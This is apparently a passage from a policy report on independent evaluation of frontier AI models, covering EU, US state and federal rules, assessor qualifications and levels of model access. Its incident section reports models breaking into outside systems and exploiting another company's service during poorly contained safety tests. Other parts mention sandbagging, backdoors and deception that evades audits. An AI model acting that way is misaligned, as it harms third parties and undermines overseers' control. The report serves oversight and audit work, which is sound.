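The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes outside evaluation the default for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators test these models for severe risks, in addition to doing its own testing.

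The code has two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model on the risk in question. It also does not need them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

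These exceptions address two of the Forum's concerns, the shortage of assessors and the time they waste on low-risk models. But the code requires the developer to look for evaluators and to explain to the EU's AI Office why it used none. The exception for similarly safe models still depends on the developer's own comparison, so an underestimate of risk could go unnoticed here too, though the AI Office can at least question the comparison. Five of the Forum's six members signed the code, and Meta refused.

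### State laws and proposals

California began by requiring disclosure in SB 53, its law on frontier models, which took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, which include publishing a frontier AI framework and reporting serious incidents to the state, but do not include an outside audit.

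Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both regulating auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires a developer to get an audit, although an audit can help reduce the developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This gives developers an incentive to get audited, but probably a weak one for a developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless and so doesn't expect to be sued.

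Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect sooner. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. He also used the order to ask for recommendations on whether the largest developers should have auditors on site, and whether outsiders should verify the safety documents companies must already publish.

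The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require companies to undergo independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a rule would address the harm a model can do before release, which the Forum's advice on timing largely leaves aside. It would also greatly increase demand for assessors.

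Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state would license the auditors and would consider having officials assign them to companies. The experts also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make every audit a little more expensive, which seems to conflict with the policy's aim of increasing the number of audits. The proposals are not binding unless California adopts them, and state legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

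Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. The audits take place whether or not a company thinks its model is dangerous, which avoids the circularity in the Forum's approach. But a company could release and replace a model between two audits.

Mandatory testing seems to have wide support. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI. But this support doesn't settle when testing should take place or who should pay for it.

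### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty to use outsiders grows with the size of the company:

- Every such developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how far it used third parties to assess the model.
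- A "large" developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own frontier AI framework. A company is large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The limits here are revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

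The annual audit resembles the Forum's confirmation, because the auditor checks the company against its own policy. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must report at least every six months and can choose to report more often. Its work also covers models that the company uses only internally.

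The bill accounts for the shortage of assessors by delaying the requirement to use one. A very large developer wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. This seems better than making assessment optional, because the requirement takes effect automatically after a verifier becomes available.

Revenue and spending are easy to measure, and a company can't lower them by testing its model badly. But they are only rough proxies for danger. A small company with a very capable model might fall below every threshold that triggers an audit. The bill lets Commerce officials raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they couldn't respond if dangerous models became much cheaper to build.

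A developer that skips a required audit faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that went a year without an audit could owe up to $365 million. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The Forum's guidance gives assessors no comparable route to the government.

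The bill would also bar states from imposing their own auditing and verification requirements for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this provision targets, so Illinois could lose its annual audit, and developers there would be subject to the federal audit instead.

That may change. The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Republican and Democratic sponsors, when LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded its status. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic authors, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in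 which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

At least one Forum member, OpenAI, has supported compulsory audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan to make companies submit their technology to third-party reviews.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

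Four Forum members signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not. The other two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not on the Forum's 2025 member list.

Each signatory agreed to put internal controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The external auditor will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could do this without measuring what the model can do. For example, if a company's controls detect only cyberattacks, they could operate as intended and still miss a biological risk.

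The accord has no capability threshold. It applies to every signatory that trains and deploys frontier models, so a company can't avoid the commitment by concluding that its latest model is safe. The companies described the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is much stronger than the Forum's cautious wording, and four of the companies that fund the Forum signed the accord.

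But the commitment is hard to enforce. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other". The National Law Review notes that the accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising it. It also doesn't set qualifications for auditors or require companies to publish the results. *US AI accord* (Kumari) adds that it specifies no single testing method. The signatories did agree that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

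The companies accepted some dates on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. Reuters (2026) reported these milestones from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep its models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways.
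- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

The accord's deadlines let an observer check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But no published milestone sets a date for finishing an assessment, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract in December, before the auditor has examined anything. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check have been written. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company for a period, serve the accord. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, so they have no deadline.

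### The triggers compared

| Text | What triggers an outside assessment | Who decides | What follows if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum report, August 2025 | A model near or past a threshold, a new mitigation, or a field in which the developer lacks data or expertise | The developer | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A highly capable model that could pose severe risks, unless it is similarly safe to a reference model or no qualified evaluator can be found | The developer applies the exceptions, and the AI Office can question its reasons | The developer must justify the omission to the AI Office |
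| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | None, since the laws regulate auditors | The developer | No penalty, but the developer loses a possible help in limiting its liability |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Every stage of training, development and deployment | The state, which might also assign the auditor | Nothing yet, because the proposals are not law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Each year from 2028, for large developers | The statute | A breach of state law |
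| FRONTIER Act, large developers (July 2026 text) | Each year, above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The statute | If enacted, up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (July 2026 text) | Continuous, with a report at least every six months, above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | The statute, with the verifier choosing whether to report more often | If enacted, up to $1 million per violation per day |
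| White House accord, September 2026 | Training and deploying frontier models, with an auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Each signatory | No legal penalty |

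## Who may assess?

A developer following the Frontier Model Forum's guidance can use any assessor it considers qualified. The Forum describes the skills an assessor needs and expects proof that the assessor can protect sensitive material, but it requires no exam or licence and keeps no list of approved organisations. In late 2026 only a few dozen organisations did this work, and California was still setting up its registry of AI auditors.

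### What the Forum asks of an assessor

An assessor needs to understand both the danger and the testing. A virologist who has never worked with language models might take a model's first refusal as proof that it can't help. The Frontier Model Forum asks for a somewhat different mix of skills for each kind of assessment:

| Kind of assessment | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Replication testing | Technical knowledge of AI models, expertise in the risk, and enough statistics to interpret the results |
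| Methodology review | Deep knowledge of evaluation science and of the risk |
| Holistic review | Expertise in the risk, experience with structured safety arguments, and the ability to anticipate how someone might exploit the system |
| Open-ended assessment | Strong elicitation skills, expertise in the risk, rigorous evaluation methods, and experience of threat modelling |
| Adversarial testing | Experience of red teaming, and specialist knowledge of ways around a safeguard |
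| Supplementation | Expertise the developer lacks, and credibility in that field |

These are sensible requirements, but the Forum doesn't explain how an assessor would show that it meets them. It names METR and Apollo Research as examples because of the methods they have developed, but doesn't present either as accredited. It says accreditation standards were still at an early stage.

The developer has to judge the assessor's competence. This is hardest in the fields where outside help matters most, because a company that hires a virologist because it lacks virology expertise will have trouble telling a good virologist from a mediocre one.

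The Forum also asks for "security readiness". Before a developer gives them privileged access, assessors must show that they follow strict rules for handling data, keep to confidentiality agreements, and control who can see sensitive information. Requiring this first makes sense because an assessor may work with a version of the model that has fewer safeguards than the public one. But the requirement probably favours established organisations over, say, a small university group with the right expertise and no secure facilities.

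### Employees as assessors

The Forum lets a company's own employees carry out open-ended assessments if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the capability assessments and mitigations, and have significant expertise in the risks.

In product testing, by contrast, the first party is the maker, the second is the customer, and a third party is independent of both. An employee of the maker is a first party, even if they work in a separate department.

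The Forum doesn't specify how independent internal assessors must be. Independence could mean that they report directly to the board and that their managers can't fire them over a bad result, or only that they didn't work on the original tests. Under the weaker reading, a company could move two researchers to a new team, let them design their own tests, and call the result third-party assessment.

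An internal team can examine unreleased models without the security arrangements an outsider would need, and it can keep testing throughout the year. Banks have internal auditors for similar reasons, but they also hire external auditors. An internal team can find the same faults as an outsider, but the public has less reason to believe it when it reports finding none.

Others have kept the two roles apart. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to have an internal team and an external auditor. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier AI companies not to own or govern the organisations whose evaluators they embed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new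 AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Later in the same passage, the Forum's report uses a better name for this work, "independent internal assessments", which makes clear who did the testing.

### Non-profits, companies and governments

Andrew Freedman gave NPR the estimate of a few dozen organisations. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations. Most of the assessors with known staff numbers are tiny compared with the companies they assess.

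METR, probably the best-known non-profit assessor, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Other non-profits include SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, and Transluce, which is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Apollo Research does similar work but is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

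The commercial firms vary more in what they do. Irregular, an Israeli company specialising in cybersecurity tests, has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. Goodfire analyses models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The large consulting firm Accenture entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business, whose staff will test safeguards at Anthropic.

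Other firms mostly measure ordinary performance, which the Forum's report excludes. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 by testing how well models do industry-specific tasks. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would develop tests with the US government's institute, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. A firm can be very good at such tests without being able to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

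Hiring more people will not be easy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the AI companies during their careers. A rule against such ties would exclude many of the best-qualified assessors.

Governments also run their own assessors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested OpenAI's models for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It has also tested the security of AI agents and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, covers similar fields and is the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

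### The UK institute and the White House

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it beforehand. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

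Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was for a delay, which is less drastic than a permanent cutoff. A senior US official told Politico that this was already the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the institute's early test of Astra presumably came after an American one.

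The US reversed the policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It therefore isn't clear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

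The Forum's guidance treats the choice of assessor as a matter between the developer and the assessor. In this case the developer's government intervened, and the institute's expertise and security made no difference.

### Registries and licences

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Governor Newsom's September order brought the registry deadline forward to 2027, though Mondaq gives the date as both 1 May and 1 December.

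To register, an auditor submits its contact details, the state laws it audits under, any relevant certifications, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. It must also follow rules on independence and keep its audit reports for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules.

Auditors don't have to show that they can test a model well in order to register. They have to list any certifications they hold, but apparently don't need to hold any. The registry should still make it easier to find out who an auditor is and to complain about a bad one.

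The registry may also leave out much of the work the Forum describes. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with California law, and the Forum's report excludes compliance assessments. An assessor who voluntarily tests a model's knowledge of pathogens would probably not have to register. Confirmation is harder to classify because California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and checking whether a company did so might count as a covered audit.

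The voluntary credential under SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable metrics and methods. The criteria aren't due until May 2027, so no assessor could hold the credential in 2026. Newsom's expert panel has proposed a licensing scheme under which the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post.

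As in California, lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards verification organisations, according to CNBC. The federal FRONTIER Act would create a national licence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards authority that would reportedly also certify auditors. Several assessors have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, but it deals more with evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest than with assessors' competence.

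### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several of the Forum's members learned that their models had broken into outside computer systems during safety tests. Irregular provided the test environment. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the setup let them reach real websites and services.

Anthropic disclosed three such breaches at the end of July. It attributed them to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The test machines had a working internet connection, although Claude's instructions described them as offline (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own cases in early August. Meta's model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by Irregular (Infosecurity Magazine, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic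 in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*).

Google was the last to disclose, in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular called all four companies' breaches one issue and had told the companies about it in late July. One small firm's error had affected four of the Forum's six members. This is a danger of having so few qualified assessors, since competing developers end up relying on the same supplier.

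Irregular may have had security readiness as the Forum defines it, which is about protecting the developer's information. Confidentiality agreements and access controls stop people from obtaining secrets they shouldn't have, but they don't stop the model from reaching systems it shouldn't touch, which is the purpose of containment. An assessor could lock its doors, encrypt its files and vet all its staff, and still connect a test machine to the internet by mistake.

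The Forum says that assessors should provide "sufficient security guarantees", particularly when they receive a model with fewer safeguards. It doesn't state that these guarantees include containment, though a developer could read it that way. The Forum also lists secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities among the areas that need more work. It had noticed part of the problem a year before the incidents, but it didn't make containment a condition for receiving a model.

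A containment requirement would have to apply to developers as well. Anthropic's account suggests that the two sides understood the machines' setup differently, and either could have checked it before the test began. Anthropic was also the first to raise the problem, which it took to Irregular after reviewing data suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. The problem is not limited to one firm, since OpenAI reported that UK AISI had detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute at least noticed the transfers itself, which suggests that assessors should monitor a test while it runs as well as check the setup beforehand.

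Confidentiality may have made the aftermath worse. On 7 August, Martin asked Irregular whether companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said that the investigation was ongoing and declined to give details. If Constantin's timeline is right, Irregular had already told Google by then. The firm may have been bound by a confidentiality agreement with its client, as the Forum expects of assessors. But the Forum's principle has no exception for an accident that harms someone outside the agreement.

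Irregular told CNBC that no model had escaped an isolated environment and that no sophisticated hacking had occurred. It is preparing a paper on how to isolate and safely run cyber evaluations. California may address the delay in disclosure. Newsom's September order asked experts to consider whether companies should also have to report loss-of-control incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The panel has since recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents to the state from 15 days to 48 hours.

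## What access and information do assessors get?

An assessor's access depends on what it and the developer agree. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers should protect their trade secrets, including model weights and training data. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In 2026, several research groups described deeper forms of access and ways to provide them securely.

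### The Forum's rule

The security principle of least privilege limits people's access to what their work requires, so that a careless employee or a stolen password does less damage. The rule suits an assessor with a fixed task, such as re-running a particular test. It is harder to apply to someone looking for problems the developer has missed, because neither side knows in advance which information will reveal them.

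The Forum says that needs vary with the kind of assessment, and that robustness assessments usually take more hands-on use of the model than confirmation does. Its suggestions are roughly these:

| Kind of assessment | Access the Forum suggests |
|---|---|
| Replication testing | A near-identical version of the model, and full documentation of the original tests, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics |
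| Methodology review | Design documents, such as test specifications, the reasoning behind them, scoring rubrics and statistical methods |
| Holistic review | The whole evidence file, including the risk analysis, test methods and results, and the thresholds and criteria for the decision |
| Open-ended assessment | A representative version of the model and the existing documentation |
| Adversarial testing | A model with representative safeguards switched on, a list of known vulnerabilities, and the developer's rules on acceptable content |
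| Supplementation | Enough context about the system to do the work, under confidentiality and security controls |

The Forum says methodology and holistic reviews require documentation, but it is more tentative about access to models. It says a representative model "may be sufficient" for open-ended work, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

A version of a model without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model, will attempt dangerous requests. Assessors often need this version to measure the model's capabilities rather than its tendency to refuse.

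The Forum wants the documents for a holistic review to be comprehensive, but it also warns that a detailed account of the safeguards could help someone defeat them. If the developer leaves material out for this reason, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether information is missing because it is sensitive or because the developer lacks evidence.

Developers can protect the weights and training data while still giving assessors limited access to them. An assessor can retrain a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It could also search the training data, without taking a copy, for the answers to a test to check that the model hadn't simply memorised them. The Forum's wording allows both arrangements but doesn't guarantee either.

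The rule's main weakness is that it limits what an assessor should receive without setting a minimum. A developer that gives an open-ended assessor the same access as a paying customer, plus the system card, could fairly claim to have provided a representative model and existing documentation. The Forum says the field still needs clear guidelines on access for each type of assessment.

### How access changes the result

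Assessors can underestimate a model's abilities if they don't have a helpful-only version to test. Suppose again that a framework sets its threshold at 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. The model can solve 60 of them, but its safety training makes it refuse half of those 60. An assessor testing the public version would measure 30% and report that the model is well below the threshold. With a helpful-only version, the same assessor would measure 60%.

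The 30% score describes what an ordinary user would get, and the 60% score describes what someone could get by defeating the refusals or stealing the weights. A capability threshold is about what the model can do, so the 60% is the right score to compare with it. The 30% is useful later, when the developer wants to know how much its safeguards help.

The assessor could try to correct for refusals by leaving them out. If the model also refuses half of the 40 tasks it can't solve, it attempts 50 tasks and solves 30, which gives the correct 60%. This only works because the refusals in the example are unrelated to difficulty. A real model may well refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and the assessor would learn little about those from the rest. The model might also give a deliberately weak answer that looks like an honest failure.

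Access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help an assessor tell whether the model won't do a task or can't. Permission to switch off the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers can also help. With the filters on, the assessor may see only that an answer was blocked, not whether it was correct.

The number of attempts also matters. In a second invented example, an assessor asks a model to break into a simulated network 20 times, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the assessor can rule out any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving

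(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 0.14, so the assessor can say only that the success rate is below about 14%. With 300 failures in 300 attempts, the bound falls to about 1%.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Whether the assessor can make 300 attempts depends on its access. If each attempt takes four hours and the developer's rate limit allows five at once, 20 attempts take 16 hours, but 300 take ten days running continuously. An assessor with one week of access couldn't finish, even if no attempt had to be rerun.

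Deeper access can reduce the number of attempts needed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some developers can let an assessor see these probabilities (usually as logarithms, or log-probabilities). If the answer to a question is a single letter, the assessor can read off the model's chance of choosing it, even if that chance is only 1%. The probabilities are less useful for a long task like breaking into a network, which a model could complete in many ways.

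### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what an assessor could ask for. It divides access into three aspects: how the assessor can use the model, what the developer tells the assessor about it, and how long the assessor has.

The Frontier Model Forum guidance describes three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, the assessor can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as log-probabilities, and lets the assessor fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access adds the rest of the inner workings, including activations (the model's internal signals as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the result).

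The information can cover the training data, the setup of the deployed system, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels, each of which includes the access below it:

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to several versions, including a helpful-only one, with chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Dangerous topics in the training data, the system prompt and tools, statements about internal test results, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
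| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | The deployed system's settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the assessor defines, and direct testing of the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the data used for safety training | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the results |

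Even AL1 gives assessors considerably more than the Forum does. It includes a helpful-only model as standard and four weeks to test it, whereas the Forum makes the helpful-only model optional and sets no minimum testing time. An assessor with AL1 access could have avoided the error in the first invented example and would have had time to finish the 300 attempts in the second.

A developer can sometimes make up for a shortage in one aspect with more of another. For instance, giving assessors log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short deadline. But Charnock and colleagues argue that the aspects aren't generally interchangeable. An assessor limited to prompts could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, even if they could read the entire training dataset. An assessor with only a few days can't make much use of extensive documentation.

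The evidence that the deepest access helps assessors is indirect. Researchers have found that white-box methods uncover harmful behaviour that prompting misses, but they tested models whose weights are public. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside assessor had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Nobody had shown that the gains carry over to closed models, though they may well do so, since closed models work in broadly similar ways.

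The levels are also meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice calls for but leaves undefined, though the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the code requires but acknowledge that others could read it differently. Assessors can use the levels to negotiate access, but not as proof of a legal right to it.

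### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, approaches the problem from the other end and asks how much confidence an audit should give the people who rely on it. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which requires more access than the one before:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
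| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents, and key staff | Abilities that are hard to elicit, differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, decisions and incidents, and interviews across several teams | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
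| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, hardware checks, and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

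The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper states. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible when the paper was published, and AAL-4 is demanding enough that the paper discusses using it to verify agreements between the United States and China.

The biggest difference from the Forum's guidance is that the auditor examines the company as well as the model. An assessor who tests only the model it receives can't tell whether the developer's staff are already using a more capable one. Records of computing use can help, because if they show a large amount of computing that no known model accounts for, the auditor has a reason to ask about it. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely bypass a rule that seems adequate as written.

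The paper also calls for auditors to have permissive rate limits, enough computing power to repeat their tests, prompt answers to follow-up questions, and an independent mediator for disputes over access. The Forum doesn't promise any of these, and it mentions computing resources only as an area for further development.

GovAI's paper on embedded assessments goes further than the January access levels, which have the same lead author. It recommends that assessors get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It also recommends that these assessments cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

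### Leaks and theft

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model without its usual filters. Even log-probabilities can leak secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A malicious assessor could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. An honest assessor's notes on how to get past the safeguards would be useful to anyone who stole them. Assessors who work for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

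In May 2026, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert mapped these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk, such as model theft, accidental exposure, or an account that stays open after the work ends.

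Every type of access carried some risk. Changing a model's internals was the most dangerous, while sending prompts and reading evaluation results were among the least dangerous. These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples involve people other than assessors, such as a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network. This leak is a strong argument against giving assessors copies of the weights, but a weaker one against giving them access through an interface.

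RUSI's matrix rates prompting as a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for theft, because a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers. Every customer can already send prompts to a released model, so giving an assessor the same access adds little risk. Access to an unreleased or helpful-only version adds more.

The two groups appear to disagree about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks and "clearly within reach" for developers. RUSI places it in its most dangerous category, partly because someone who alters a model can remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. The risk depends largely on which copy the assessor alters, since changes to the model that customers use could affect all of them. RUSI recommends isolated fine-tuning as a control, and changes to an isolated copy affect nobody else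 if the developer deletes it afterwards. The assessor could still learn how to remove the safeguards, so the developer would also need to protect the results.

### Technical and contractual answers

Most of the proposed protections already exist in other industries. The technical ones include:

- **Controlled interfaces.** The assessor runs grey-box or even some white-box tests through an interface, and the weights never leave the developer's servers.
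- **Temporary accounts.** Access expires automatically, and a log records what the assessor did and which files it opened.
- **Secure enclaves.** A sealed part of a computer chip runs the test so that the developer can't see the assessor's questions and the assessor can't see the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.
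- **Clean rooms.** Assessors read the most sensitive documents in a controlled room or on a monitored company device. Companies use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets before a merger.

Contracts can address risks that technical controls leave open. A confidentiality agreement can make an assessor liable for a leak, require it to destroy data when it finishes, and forbid it from training another model on the answers it collects. These terms should deter a reputable organisation that depends on developers' trust, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the assessor's computers, so technical controls matter more for protecting the weights.

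Assessors also need to keep their tests secret from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* says a secure test environment should stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them, and the assessor would have to write new ones. The Forum discusses how assessors should protect developers' information but not how developers should protect assessors' tests.

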